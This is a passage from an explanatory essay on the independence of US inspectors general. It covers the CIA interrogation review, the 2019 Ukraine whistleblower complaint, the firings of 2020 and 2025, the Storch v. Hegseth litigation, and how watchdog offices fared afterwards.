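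Secrecy rules also let agencies resist less openly. An agency can't deny the intelligence community's inspector general access to material because of its classification level alone. But under the U.S. Code, the inspector general's control over staffing doesn't include security decisions, so an agency can delay an inquiry by being slow to clear investigators. The director of national intelligence must also agree before the inspector general asks another department for help.

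### The CIA's interrogation program

The CIA's treatment of prisoners after 2001 severely tested these arrangements. From 2002 the agency held suspected terrorists in secret prisons abroad and used waterboarding and other harsh techniques on some of them, with the approval of the Office of Legal Counsel. In November 2002 a senior CIA official told the office of the inspector general, John Helgerson, about the program and the death of a detainee. Helgerson began a review in January 2003, after allegations that interrogators had used unauthorized techniques, and finished it in May 2004.

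Helgerson's investigators interviewed officials, read cables from the prisons and watched videotapes of interrogations, which the CIA later destroyed, in 2005. They reported that interrogators had used the waterboard 183 times on Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the chief planner of the September 11 attacks, and at least 83 times on another prisoner, Abu Zubaydah. Interrogators had also poured far more water than government lawyers had been told to expect. An officer had threatened a third prisoner with a handgun and a power drill. Helgerson accepted that the program had produced useful intelligence but found it hard to show that the harsh techniques had produced it.

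The director did not forbid the review, and Helgerson's staff saw enough to contradict the account that the legal approval relied on. The CIA suspended the techniques for a time in 2004, but the Office of Legal Counsel approved them again in 2005. The program continued on a smaller scale until President Barack Obama ended it in January 2009. At first only the leaders of the intelligence committees could read the review. The public saw a redacted version in August 2009, after the American Civil Liberties Union sued for it. A later criminal investigation into the treatment of detainees ended in 2012 without charges.

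The review also had consequences for the inspector general. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, ordered an inquiry into Helgerson's office and put Robert Deitz, a lawyer on his staff, in charge. Some CIA officers had complained that the office treated them unfairly and left cases open for too long. Members of Congress objected to the agency investigating its inspector general. Hayden had some legal basis, since the statute places the inspector general under the director's "general supervision." Helgerson stayed in office and in 2008 accepted several changes, including an ombudsman to hear complaints about his investigators.

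It is hard to say whether the inquiry intimidated anyone. The complaints may have been justified, and the changes were modest. But if inspectors general know that a critical report may lead the director to examine their office, they have a reason to be careful, even if the director can't dismiss them.

### Learning too late, or being unable to tell Congress

Helgerson learned of the interrogation program within months, but the National Security Agency's inspector general didn't learn of the agency's warrantless surveillance until about ten months after it began. Officials who decide who may know about a secret program can keep an inspector general from investigating it without using the formal power to forbid an inquiry.

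A complaint in 2019 met a different obstacle. Employees of intelligence agencies and their contractors can send a complaint to Congress through an inspector general if it involves an "urgent concern," such as a serious violation of law in an intelligence activity. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. If it is, the inspector general sends it to the director, who must forward it to the intelligence committees within seven days.

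In August 2019 Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, received a complaint about a call in which President Trump had asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a political rival. Atkinson found the complaint credible and urgent and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence. Maguire did not forward it to the congressional intelligence committees by the deadline. The Office of Legal Counsel advised that the president's conduct on a diplomatic call was not an intelligence activity, so the duty to forward the complaint didn't apply. Atkinson told the committees that the complaint existed but did not reveal its contents. They received it in late September, after public pressure and after the House opened an impeachment inquiry.

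The episode shows that an inspector general may have the facts but be unable to deliver them, and that revealing the existence of a complaint can be enough to start a political fight if some members of Congress want one.

Congress later closed part of the gap. Since March 2022 the inspector general has had "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern. That December Congress also widened the definition of an urgent concern from activities under the director of national intelligence's authority to any federal intelligence activity that is a matter of national security. But the director still forwards the complaint, and the U.S. Code bars courts from reviewing what the director does with it. A lawyer could also still argue that a particular presidential act was not an intelligence activity.

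Full access to records may not be enough for an inspector general to investigate a program that uses AI. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel 2025), a review of Ashley Deeks's book, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, agrees that the combination of secrecy and opaque systems will make inspectors general's work harder. Government lawyers, for example, will struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially if a private contractor trained it. An inspector general would probably have the same trouble. The CIA's inspector general can interview a contractor's employees, but the CIA's director decides whether to penalize a contractor that won't cooperate.

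Patel also points out that rules about notifying Congress assume separate, identifiable actions, while some military AI systems may run continuously in the background. Inspectors general have a related problem, because many of their investigations start with an event, such as a complaint or a death. If an AI system gives slightly worse advice over several months, there may be no event to report.

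### What scholars have made of these reviews

In a 2013 *Stanford Law Review* article, Stanford law professor Shirin Sinnar compared prominent national security reviews from the years after 2001. She found that the best of them exposed secret practices and identified legal violations that no court had examined, but she considered reviews of that quality exceptional. The reviews seldom led to a remedy for the people whose rights the government had violated, or to consequences for senior officials.

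One of the more effective reviews came in 2007, when the Justice Department's inspector general, Glenn Fine, reported that the FBI had misused national security letters, which demand customer records from companies without a judge's approval. The FBI then tightened its controls. The case favored an inspector general because the agency's leaders could fix the problem without giving up the program or blaming the White House.

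Jack Goldsmith took a more favorable view of inspectors general in his book *Power and Constraint* (2012). He argued that presidents after 2001 faced unusually heavy scrutiny from inspectors general, government lawyers, courts, reporters and human rights groups. In his account, Helgerson's review mattered because it made CIA officials more cautious and gave lawyers and members of Congress facts they could use and would otherwise have lacked. Goldsmith had himself led the Office of Legal Counsel in 2003 and 2004 and withdrawn some of its advice on interrogation.

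Much of the disagreement between Sinnar and Goldsmith comes from how they define success. Sinnar asks whether a review helped the people whose rights were at stake, and the 2004 review did little for them. Goldsmith asks whether the executive branch as a whole became more constrained, and the review contributed to that, though slowly.

Both conclusions also rest on reviews that eventually became known. Nobody outside the government can study an inquiry that a director stopped or an inspector general chose not to begin, so the record probably makes the office look more effective than it is. Goldsmith's argument depends on publicity too, since reporters and courts can build on a review only if they learn about it. If a program stayed secret, an inspector general would have to rely on the agency's leaders and a few members of Congress.

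### Who supervises the inspectors general

The CIA officers who complained about Helgerson raised a common objection. Inspectors general choose most of their own targets with only general supervision from agency heads, and their reports can ruin a career without a trial. A lazy or biased inspector general may also do harm by calling a bad program sound, which gives the agency a defense against its critics.

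Inspectors general also check one another. The U.S. Code requires each semiannual report to include the results of any review of the office by another inspector general's office and to list the recommendations the reviewed office has not carried out. An Integrity Committee, made up mostly of inspectors general, handles allegations against them and their senior staff. A 2022 amendment, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Amendments Not Shown in Text*, requires the committee's chair to immediately report serious problems in an inspector general's office.

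The committee's members are still judging their colleagues, and they can't dismiss anyone. The president can dismiss an inspector general, but may be content with a weak one. Defenders of the system can reply that closer supervision by the agency or the White House would be worse, because it would give more control to the people under investigation.

Patel suggests making agencies' internal oversight staff answer to the congressional committees that oversee those agencies, with minimum staffing levels set by law. That would reduce the conflict of interest, but Roberts's objection in *Slaughter* to officials who answer to Congress would probably apply.

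## The firings of inspectors general in 2020 and 2025

Dismissal is the most direct way to stop an inspector general, but presidents seldom used it for most of the office's history. The main exception before 2020 came when the office was just over two years old.

### Reagan, Obama and the 30-day rule

Ronald Reagan removed every inspector general on 20 January 1981, the day he took office. He removed 15, including acting officials, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025). Storch, Missal, Grimm and colleagues (2025), inspectors general who lost their jobs under Trump, count 16 in the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* that began their lawsuit. The law at the time required Reagan to give Congress his reasons but not to notify it beforehand (Congressional Research Service, 2020).

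The senior Democrat and senior Republican on the House committee that oversaw the law objected that the firings could politicize the office. Reagan then renominated five of the people he had dismissed, and the dispute died down. The committee's chairman, L. H. Fountain, welcomed the renominations at a hearing that April, but he thought the firings had already done serious damage because they made inspectors general look like ordinary political appointees.

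After that, every new president from 1989 to 2021, including Trump in 2017, kept the inspectors general he inherited. This was a custom, and a president who broke it risked only criticism.

Congress added the notice requirement in the Inspector General Reform Act of 2008. A Senate committee report on the bill, which Storch and colleagues quote, described the purpose as "an appropriate dialogue with Congress" when a planned removal looked political. The month's notice gives members time to ask questions and press the president to change his mind. The 2008 law required only "reasons," so a president could comply with a sentence or two.

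Barack Obama used the new procedure on 11 June 2009, when he told Congress that he intended to remove Gerald Walpin, the inspector general of the Corporation for National and Community Service, which runs volunteer programs. Some members of Congress objected, as some have to every removal since 2008.

### The removals of 2020

Between early April and mid-May 2020, Trump removed two Senate-confirmed inspectors general and replaced two acting ones. The law treated confirmed and acting inspectors general differently.

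Michael Atkinson, the inspector general of the intelligence community, was the first confirmed official Trump removed. Atkinson had told Congress about the Ukraine complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump gave Congress 30 days' notice and said only that he had lost confidence in Atkinson. On 8 April, Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican who had long defended inspectors general, and other senators wrote to Trump about the removal.

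In mid-May Trump gave notice that he was removing Steven Linick, the State Department's inspector general, again citing a general loss of confidence. Storch and colleagues, citing a *Washington Post* report, write that Linick had also handled matters connected with the impeachment. Members of both parties asked for specific reasons in both cases.

Trump complied with the 2008 law each time. But his explanation, that he had lost confidence in the inspector general, was of little use to Congress because nobody can check whether a president has lost confidence in someone. If he had accused Atkinson or Linick of a particular mistake, a committee could have looked for evidence of it.

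The Congressional Research Service warned in May 2020 that acting inspectors general might not have the same safeguards as confirmed ones, although some had been acting for years. A month earlier, on 7 April, Trump had replaced Glenn Fine, the acting inspector general of the Defense Department, with Sean O'Donnell, the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency. In 2007 Fine had exposed the FBI's misuse of national security letters. Officials had just chosen him to oversee the government's roughly $2 trillion in pandemic relief, and he lost that role too.

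On 15 May Trump replaced Mitch Behm, the acting inspector general of the Transportation Department, with Howard Elliott. Elliott kept his job running the department's pipeline and hazardous materials agency, so he was in charge of auditing a department while managing part of it. Congress had created inspectors general to avoid that conflict of interest. Democrats in Congress opened an investigation into the appointment.

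Some counts of the 2020 removals are higher. In *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries*, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a liberal research institute, counts five and considers them apparent retaliation for critical reports or attempts to prevent unwanted investigations. Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, called the firings a "threat to accountable democracy."

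The evidence of a motive is strongest for Atkinson, whose handling of one complaint had helped to get the president impeached. Fine had little time to offend anyone before he lost his post early in the relief effort, so Trump may simply have wanted someone else watching the money. In Behm's case, the choice of successor is more suspicious than the removal. A president can have good reasons to replace a temporary official, but it is hard to think of a good reason to choose one of the managers whom the office audits.

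### What Congress changed in 2022

Congress responded with the Securing Inspector General Independence Act of 2022, which passed both houses by wide margins. The removal of Fine was part of the motivation, according to the magazine Reason (2025). The Act dealt with most of the weaknesses that the 2020 removals had revealed:

- The president's reasons for a removal must now amount to a "substantive rationale" and be "detailed and case-specific." A general loss of confidence would probably not be enough.
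- The president must give Congress 15 days' notice, with similar reasons, before putting an inspector general on leave. During the 30 days before a removal, the president can't do this at all without a finding that the inspector general's presence at work is a threat. If the president makes that finding and explains it to Congress, the leave can start the same day.
- An inspector general's deputy now fills a vacancy automatically, unless the president gives notice and picks someone else from an inspector general's office.
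- If the president has not nominated a successor within 210 days, he must give Congress his reasons and a target date.

The notice requirement depends on the limit on leave. Without that limit, a president could notify Congress in the morning and send the inspector general home that afternoon, and the 30 days would protect only the inspector general's salary. The law also requires the acting inspector general to give Congress a list of the office's projects within 15 days of a removal, which makes it harder to drop an investigation unnoticed.

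The rule on acting officials would have barred Elliott from replacing Behm, because Elliott didn't work for an inspector general. O'Donnell could still have replaced Fine, but Trump would have had to wait a month.

Congress did not require the president to have a good reason for removing an inspector general, and Storch and colleagues accept that the rationale doesn't have to amount to cause. The removal clause also provides no consequence for a president who ignores it. Congress seems to have assumed that presidents would follow the procedure, as they had until then.

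President Joe Biden gave Congress notice on 29 March 2024 before removing Martin Dickman, the inspector general of the Railroad Retirement Board, whom the inspectors general's own Integrity Committee had investigated for misconduct. He gave more detailed reasons than earlier presidents had, but Senator Chuck Grassley still thought them inadequate. That May Biden also gave Congress notice and his reasons before replacing the acting inspector general of the Commerce Department with a senior official from the Interior Department's inspector general's office.

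### The dismissals of 24 January 2025

On the evening of Friday 24 January 2025, four days after Trump's second inauguration, inspectors general across the government received nearly identical emails from the White House personnel office. Phyllis Fong, the Agriculture Department's inspector general since 2002, got hers at 7:37 p.m. Sergio Gor, the office's director, wrote on Trump's behalf in a two-sentence message that "due to changing priorities" her position was "terminated, effective immediately," and thanked her for her service.

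Most reports put the number dismissed at 17. *Report Outlines Contributions of Inspectors General Fired by Trump* (Cornett, 2025) counts 18 agencies, and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025) counts 15 of the 25 inspectors general then serving with Senate confirmation. The totals probably differ because the sources counted different things. For example, Hannibal "Mike" Ware was the confirmed inspector general of the Small Business Administration and the acting one at the Social Security Administration, so he could count as one person or two posts.

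Among the cabinet departments, Trump spared only the inspectors general of Justice and Homeland Security. The eight fired inspectors general who later sued had overseen agencies that spend more than $5 trillion a year and employ about 80 percent of the federal workforce.

Ware, who also chaired the inspectors general's council, wrote to the White House that same day that the council did not consider the dismissals "legally sufficient." Fong came to work the following Monday for the same reason and held several meetings before department employees cut off her computer access, took her phone and deactivated her badge. The other agencies locked out their inspectors general in similar ways. The dismissals took effect in practice even though they might have been invalid, because the agencies' managers controlled the buildings and computer networks and did what the White House wanted.

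Grassley, who by then chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Richard Durbin, its senior Democrat, wrote to Trump on 28 January. They pointed out that Congress had received neither the notice nor the reasons that the law requires, and asked him to send the reasons immediately. He had not publicly answered when the lawsuit began two weeks later. The senators didn't ask him to reverse the firings, but several other members of Congress called for the reinstatement of one or more of the inspectors general.

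Trump defended the firings to reporters on 25 January as "a very common thing to do." He said he didn't know the inspectors general, but that some people thought some of them were unfair or not doing their jobs. The White House called those fired "rogue, partisan bureaucrats who have weaponized the justice system," according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025).

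These explanations don't fit together well. "Changing priorities" is a reason to replace people who carry out policy, which inspectors general don't do. A former inspector general told Public Citizen, an advocacy group, that anyone who promotes an administration's priorities is "in the wrong job." The charge of partisanship was also weak when applied to the whole group. Trump had nominated Ware in his first term and had made Robert Storch, the dismissed Pentagon inspector general, inspector general of the National Security Agency. George W. Bush had appointed Fong. The only comparable precedent was Reagan's firings 44 years earlier, and Reagan had brought back a third of those he dismissed.

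A new president has some reason to want his own inspectors general. The Constitution makes him responsible for the executive branch, and he might ignore the findings of an inspector general he distrusts. But the 2022 law still allowed him to replace them. Trump could have sent the notices on his first day in office and dismissed everyone lawfully in February.

Public Citizen counts at least four more firings after January, for a total of 21. On 10 February the inspector general of the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid, published a notice warning that the administration's cuts had left oversight of humanitarian aid "largely non-operational." Trump fired him soon afterward. The timing strongly suggests retaliation, more so than anything about the mass dismissals.

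By September 2025, Trump had also replaced three acting inspectors general. One was René Rocque at the Education Department, who had told Congress that officials were obstructing an investigation into the effects of staff cuts. The 2022 law allows such a replacement if the new person comes from an inspector general's office and Congress gets notice, so it is still easy to replace an acting inspector general who complains to Congress.

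### *Storch v. Hegseth*

Eight of the dismissed inspectors general, led by Storch, sued on 12 February 2025. They asked for a declaration that they still held their posts, an order letting them return to work, and back pay. Two days later they requested an emergency order, which Judge Ana Reyes refused the same day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

The plaintiffs argued that a removal without notice has no legal effect. The law requires the president to write to Congress "not later than 30 days before the removal," so in their view they would remain inspectors general until he followed the procedure.

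The Justice Department answered that the president may remove inspectors general "at any time and with no preconditions." Its lawyers pointed out that the statute puts the power to remove and the duty to notify Congress in separate sentences, with "no grammatical connection between them," as TribLive reported. On this reading, a president who sends no notice has broken a duty to Congress, but the removal is still valid. The government also argued that the notice clause would be unconstitutional if it limited the power to remove.

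The textual argument is stronger than it first looks, because laws often impose duties without voiding everything done in breach of them, and the clause specifies no consequence if notice never comes. However, the words "before the removal" make little sense unless Congress meant the notice to come first, and the waiting period would have little effect if a president could skip it without consequence.

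Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer and 28 other Senate Democrats filed a brief supporting the inspectors general, according to Law360's *STORCH et al v. HEGSETH et al*. Florida and 19 other states backed the administration. So did Soskin (2025), a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, who argued in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* that the Constitution makes removal at will "the overwhelming default rule" and that none of the narrow exceptions covered the plaintiffs.

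In her decision of 24 September 2025, Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the Inspector General Act. Nobody disputed the facts. He had sent Congress no notice and no reasons, and an email about changing priorities did not count as either. Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law* reported that she also connected the 2022 amendments to Trump's first term, when he had removed inspectors general and given no reason beyond a loss of confidence.

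She nevertheless refused to reinstate anyone. A court will not normally order a person's return to office without proof of irreparable harm, meaning harm that money can't make good later. Her reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Nobody disputed that the president may remove inspectors general. The Act entitled the plaintiffs only to a 30-day delay and an explanation to Congress.
2. What they lost personally was therefore 30 days of work, and that is not irreparable.
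3. Any damage to the offices they had led was harm to an institution, and it was "unclear" why that would give an individual a right to return. Besides, the offices were still operating under acting heads.
4. If she reinstated them, Trump could send the notices and remove them lawfully a month later.

She concluded that the failure to give notice was "a statutory violation, not a structural breach." She praised the plaintiffs at length and wrote that they had "deserved better from their government." Trump had also fired Mark Greenblatt, the Interior Department's inspector general, who did not sue. Greenblatt told Government Executive that the recognition mattered and that he hoped it would lead to stronger protections.

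View from Three Capitals (2025), a personal blog, questioned the fourth step, asking why anyone should assume that Trump would give notice the second time, since he believes that the Constitution lets him ignore the requirement. It also objected that the plaintiffs had been out of office for eight months, not 30 days, and that even one more month would let people report fraud to an inspector general they trusted.

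Reyes also undervalued the explanation that the law requires. If Trump had followed the law, he would have had to give Congress specific reasons for dismissing each of about 17 people. The day after the firings, he told reporters that he didn't know them. Some of his reasons might have been embarrassing or plainly wrong, and Congress could have used them. He might have decided that a few of the dismissals weren't worth the trouble. At the March hearing, Reyes had worried that Trump could immediately put reinstated inspectors general on leave, but the 2022 law allows that only if he finds that the person is a threat and gives Congress his reasons.

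In the judge's favor, the law requires the president to explain a removal to Congress, and Congress wasn't a plaintiff. Twenty-nine senators filed a brief, but neither house sued or passed anything. It would be odd to give eight people their jobs back because the president had failed to notify Congress. Part of the problem is the statute, which gives Congress a right to information but gives inspectors general no clear way to enforce it. The result gives future presidents an incentive to skip the notice, since they can then remove an inspector general at once, without waiting a month or giving reasons, and face at most a claim for back pay.

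Reyes left that claim undecided. She put the case on hold until the Supreme Court ruled in *Slaughter*, since limits on removal were already "on thin—and rapidly melting—ice." After the ruling, the two sides filed a joint report on 13 July 2026. A week later Reyes ordered both sides to request, by 3 August, a conference on their planned motions for summary judgment. Summary judgment is a ruling without a trial when the important facts aren't in dispute. She set the conference for the week of 24 August. When she gave that order, neither side had filed its motion, and the plaintiffs had not gotten their jobs back or received any money.

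The amount of pay at stake, like the rest of the case, depends on the notice requirement. If the removals were void until Trump gave proper notice, the government might owe the plaintiffs pay for many months. If the breach cost them only the notice period, it might owe each of them about a month's salary. If the requirement is unconstitutional, it probably owes them nothing, so the courts may finally settle whether the requirement is valid when they rule on the pay claims.

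### Whether the notice requirement survives *Slaughter*

Even before the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*, Reyes called the constitutional question "a close call under the best of circumstances." *Slaughter* struck down a limit on the president's reasons for removing a commissioner. Under the notice requirement, the president is free to choose his reasons, but he must state them and then wait.

The first objection to the requirement is that its demand for reasons could amount to a very weak form of for-cause protection, as Lawfare suggested in January 2025. A president who wants someone else in the job has no "case-specific" reason to offer, so a strict reading would stop him from removing the inspector general. The wait also weakens the president's control. For a month, an official he no longer trusts can go on issuing subpoenas and may publish a damaging report, and he can't send that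 official home without finding that the official poses a threat. Roberts's comparison of removal to the pardon also counts against the requirement, however short the wait.

Defenders of the notice requirement can answer that it never prevents a removal. The clause first confirms that the president may remove an inspector general, and every president who gave notice between 2009 and 2024 got the removal he wanted. The Congressional Research Service observed after *Slaughter* that the Court has never questioned general procedural rules that Congress sets for how agencies do their work. That helps the defenders somewhat, but rules for how an agency writes regulations differ greatly from rules for how a president dismisses people. *Trump v. Cook* offers little more support. The Court required notice before the removal of a Federal Reserve governor only because the governor had valid protection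 from removal without cause.

The first ruling on inferior officers after *Slaughter* is more encouraging. Mary Comans, the chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, sued over her dismissal in February 2025. The government argued that the principles of *Slaughter* reach beyond principal officers. Judge Michael Nachmanoff disagreed (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth 2026, *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*). He asked whether the limit on removal "impedes the President's ability to perform his constitutional duty" and answered with "a clear 'no.'" A 30-day wait would very probably pass the same test.

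Inspectors general are a harder case than Comans for two reasons. First, Nachmanoff relied on *Perkins*, which concerned officers appointed by the heads of departments. That describes the 30 inspectors general at smaller agencies, whose agency heads must give Congress the same notice, but not the 35 whom the president appoints. Second, Baker and colleagues defend *Perkins* by arguing that a superior can override an inferior officer's decisions, so the president keeps control through the chain of command. The head of an agency usually can't override an inspector general's decision to investigate. A defender could reply that there is less to override, because an inspector general can only recommend changes. That seems right for audits but less convincing for subpoenas and criminal investigations.

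A court could also strike down the 30-day wait but keep the duty to give Congress detailed reasons, since Congress often requires the executive branch to report on what it has done. That would bring back something close to the law that applied to Reagan, with a stricter standard for the explanation. Congress would still learn why an inspector general was removed, but too late to argue for keeping them.

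## What happens to a watchdog office after its head is fired

One reason Judge Reyes gave for not reinstating the eight inspectors general was that their offices were still operating without them. An inspector general's office may employ more than a thousand people, and its auditors and investigators are career civil servants who keep their jobs when the head is fired. Open cases stay open, and a deputy normally takes charge. Any damage comes over the following months and depends on who runs the office next and what staff and money they have.

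### Acting heads

A deputy who takes over can still produce serious work. After Trump fired Storch, a career official named Steven Stebbins led the Pentagon's inspector general's office until the Senate confirmed a successor. Stebbins completed a report that strongly criticized Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth over "Signalgate," in which senior officials used the messaging app Signal to discuss planned military strikes. *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, an article in Executive Functions, a newsletter about presidential power, suggests that Hegseth let him finish because the episode was too embarrassing to defend and because the Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for the investigation.

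Acting heads without that kind of support have done worse. Trump replaced René Rocque at the Education Department less than two weeks after she complained to House committees about obstruction. Joe Allen, who led the inspector general's office at the Federal Housing Finance Agency, lost his job in November 2025 while preparing to tell Congress that the agency was not cooperating with him, according to press reports. The agency's director had already bypassed Allen's office and sent mortgage fraud allegations against several of Trump's opponents to the Justice Department.

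The Federal Vacancies Reform Act generally limits acting service to 210 days after a post becomes vacant, even for the president's own choice. In October 2025 Trump made Don Berthiaume, who had spent his career in inspectors general's offices, the acting inspector general at the Justice Department. He had to step down in January 2026, and the deputy, William Blier, performed the duties without the acting title, according to Government Executive's *Newest inspector general nominees show shift from overtly political backgrounds* (2026). The Education Department's office had three acting heads in 2025. Such turnover makes it hard to begin an audit that may take a year or more, because the person who approves it may be gone in a few months.

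Acting heads also had a reputation for caution before Trump took office. Danielle Brian, who ran the Project on Government Oversight, an advocacy group, told The Washington Times (2017) that they "keep their heads down." Stebbins and Rocque didn't, but the decision to replace Rocque gave other acting heads a reason to be cautious.

### Empty posts and new appointees

Some inspector general posts had long vacancies before 2025. The State Department had no permanent inspector general for five years under Obama, and by 2017 the Interior Department had been without one for eight years. But many more posts were empty at once in 2025. *Undoing Accountability* (Pasternak 2026), a report for Public Citizen, cites a Partnership for Public Service count that found more than 75 percent of presidentially appointed posts vacant in October 2025. The advocacy group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics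 in Washington later put the figure at over 55 percent in *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*. Trump sent the Senate only nine inspector general nominees in 2025.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, records vacancies in senior posts. Its entry for the intelligence community's watchdog, *Inspector General*, lists the acting officials and the nominee. Such records can show how long a post lacked a confirmed head, but not which investigations the office would have opened under one.

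The Senate confirmed the first replacement for an inspector general fired in January 2025, Cheryl Mason at Veterans Affairs, on 31 July 2025 by 53 votes to 45 (for250more, *OIG Nominees Confirmed in 2025*). On 18 December it confirmed five more in a single 53–43 vote.

| Department or agency | New inspector general | Earlier roles | Time without a confirmed head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Cheryl Mason | Senior adviser to the department's secretary; earlier, chair of the Board of Veterans' Appeals | About 6 months |
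| Labor | Anthony D'Esposito | Republican congressman; New York City detective | Nearly 11 months |
| Agriculture | John Walk | Senior adviser to the department's secretary; lawyer in Trump's first White House | Nearly 11 months |
| Health and Human Services | Thomas March Bell | Official at the same department in Trump's first term | Nearly 11 months |
| Defense | Platte Moring | Deputy general counsel at the same department in Trump's first term | Less than a year |
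| Small Business Administration | William Kirk | Lawyer at the Education Department under Trump; several posts in an inspector general's office | Less than a year |
| Justice | Don Berthiaume | Career in inspectors general's offices | About 14 months |

The Justice Department's vacancy, by contrast, arose when Michael Horowitz left in June 2025 to become the Federal Reserve's inspector general. The Senate confirmed Berthiaume on 7 August 2026 (Newhouse, 2026, *Key oversight and federal workforce nominees confirmed by Senate*).

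The new appointments also complicated the lawsuit. When Mason's nomination advanced in June 2025, the fired inspectors general asked Reyes to rule quickly. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Pick for Health Department Watchdog Confirmed by Senate* (2025), Democrats argued during Bell's confirmation that the post was not legally open because Trump had dismissed Christi Grimm without notice. If a court reinstated an inspector general after the Senate had confirmed a successor, it would have to decide which of the two held the office.

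Six of the first eight inspectors general confirmed had worked in one of Trump's administrations, according to Government Executive's *Most newly confirmed Trump inspectors general previously worked in his administration* (2026). Mason, Walk and Christopher Fox, the intelligence community's inspector general, had all been senior advisers to the heads of the agencies they now audit. The law requires presidents to choose inspectors general "solely on the basis of integrity and demonstrated ability," according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. In practice the Senate decides whether nominees meet that standard, and a majority voted to confirm these eight.

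Faith Williams of the Project on Government Oversight argued that such appointees should recuse themselves from reviewing programs they had worked on. Mark Greenblatt, the fired Interior Department inspector general, thought recusal would not be enough, because employees would still be writing about something that could embarrass their boss. Bell told senators that his audits would "support the initiatives of President Trump" and the health secretary, which is the job of a policy official.

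By May 2026 the nominations looked more conventional. Greenblatt, who had criticized many of Trump's choices, called Berthiaume "a straight shooter." Heidi Semann, the Education Department nominee, had worked in the Federal Reserve inspector general's office, though Greenblatt wondered about her rapid rise.

Trump then nominated Dennis Kirk to lead the Interior Department's office. Kirk had worked in the White House budget office and co-written a chapter of Project 2025, a conservative plan for remaking the federal government. In 2025 the administration had placed him in the intelligence community inspector general's office as a special adviser. Greenblatt's Daily Beast essay, *Is This Trump's Latest Attempt to Cover Up His Reflecting Pool Debacle?*, describes that placement as unlike anything he had seen in 20 years of oversight work. The placement didn't require a firing or a notice to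 Congress. By early December 2026, Senate committees were considering nominees for six more offices, including Interior and Education, according to *Six Watchdogs Get Walked Through the Senate Before the Landlord Changes* (2026), an article in Bureaucracy Times, a small site that sounds satirical.

### Money and staff

In September 2025 the administration withheld money that Congress had approved for the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, which coordinates the offices and runs many of their websites. Its acting chair, Tammy Hull, warned Congress on 27 September that Oversight.gov and 28 offices' websites would be disrupted on 1 October. Whistleblowers would then be unable to file anonymous complaints online with those offices. The council furloughed 25 employees and its website went offline for a time. Senators Chuck Grassley and Susan Collins, both Republicans,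 pressed the White House budget office to release the money, and the office released some of it.

Hull is also the Postal Service's inspector general, the one with the strongest protection from removal. That protection did not extend to the council's budget, and a cut to shared services affects offices regardless of how well protected they are.

A bill in the House would abolish the council and move some of its duties to the same budget office, which answers directly to the president. The council's Integrity Committee, which investigates inspectors general, met all its deadlines in only 24 percent of cases, according to a GAO audit cited in The Daily Signal's *Who's Watching the Watchdogs?*. The law allows 150 days for an investigation, but the shortest took 427. These delays are a reason to give the committee more staff or stricter rules rather than to abolish the council.

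The offices have also lost staff. Pasternak compared federal personnel data for 2024 and 2026 and found that inspector general offices had shrunk by about 12 percent overall, through early retirements, attrition and some firings. The ten offices he lists went from 8,007 employees to 6,843. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *U.S. Government Inspectors General Systematically Losing Independence Under Trump* summarizes a *Washington Post* investigation that found a larger loss since January 2025, 16.6 percent, which was more than in the government as a whole.

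Firing the inspectors general probably did not cause most of these staff losses. Justice and Homeland Security were the only two cabinet departments whose inspectors general Trump did not fire in January 2025. Their watchdog offices lost 13 and 12 percent of their staff, about as much as the offices at Defense and Agriculture, whose inspectors general he fired. Congress did not force the reductions either, since on average it did not cut the offices' funding, despite repeated requests from the administration. An administration can shrink a watchdog office without a funding cut by encouraging federal employees to leave.

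### Avoiding trouble

The most detailed account of how the work has changed is *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*, an August 2026 article by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, which interviewed 11 current and former staff members. Most spoke anonymously and some may resent their new bosses, but Mason confirmed several of their claims about Veterans Affairs.

Mason ended her predecessors' practice of publishing early alerts about urgent problems after the secretary's office complained that the alerts distracted senior staff. She also stopped offering to brief congressional committees before a report came out. Draft reports that NOTUS obtained show that she removed sections on how the loss of primary care doctors was affecting the health system. Mason said the alerts were burdensome and had little effect, and told staff that the deleted material fell outside the report's scope. She said she passed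 on the secretary's concerns but made the final decisions herself.

The Inspector General Act stops the heads of most departments from blocking an audit, but it can't stop an inspector general from agreeing with the secretary about what to leave out. A secretary with a sympathetic inspector general therefore rarely needs the power to forbid an inquiry.

Fox's handling of one complaint raises the same problem in the intelligence agencies. In May 2025 a whistleblower filed a classified complaint that reportedly concerned an intercepted conversation about Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law. The whistleblower's lawyer accused Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, of delaying its delivery to Congress for political reasons. In February 2026 Fox told the intelligence committees that he did not think the complaint met the test for an urgent concern, though he would send them some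 of the documents. The complaint's credibility is disputed, and Fox may have been right. But Congress had given the inspector general sole authority over such decisions after the Ukraine affair, and the inspector general was now a former adviser to Gabbard.

At the Labor Department, D'Esposito fired the career official in charge of investigations soon after arriving, according to two people who spoke to NOTUS. That official had been leading an inquiry into the labor secretary, Lori Chavez-DeRemer. The Education Department's office moved a senior investigator to a technology job, and an employee said that agents there now worry about attracting attention. Either decision could have had an ordinary explanation, but staff who don't know it may still become more cautious, and there would be no record of the reports they decided not to propose.

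### Counting reports

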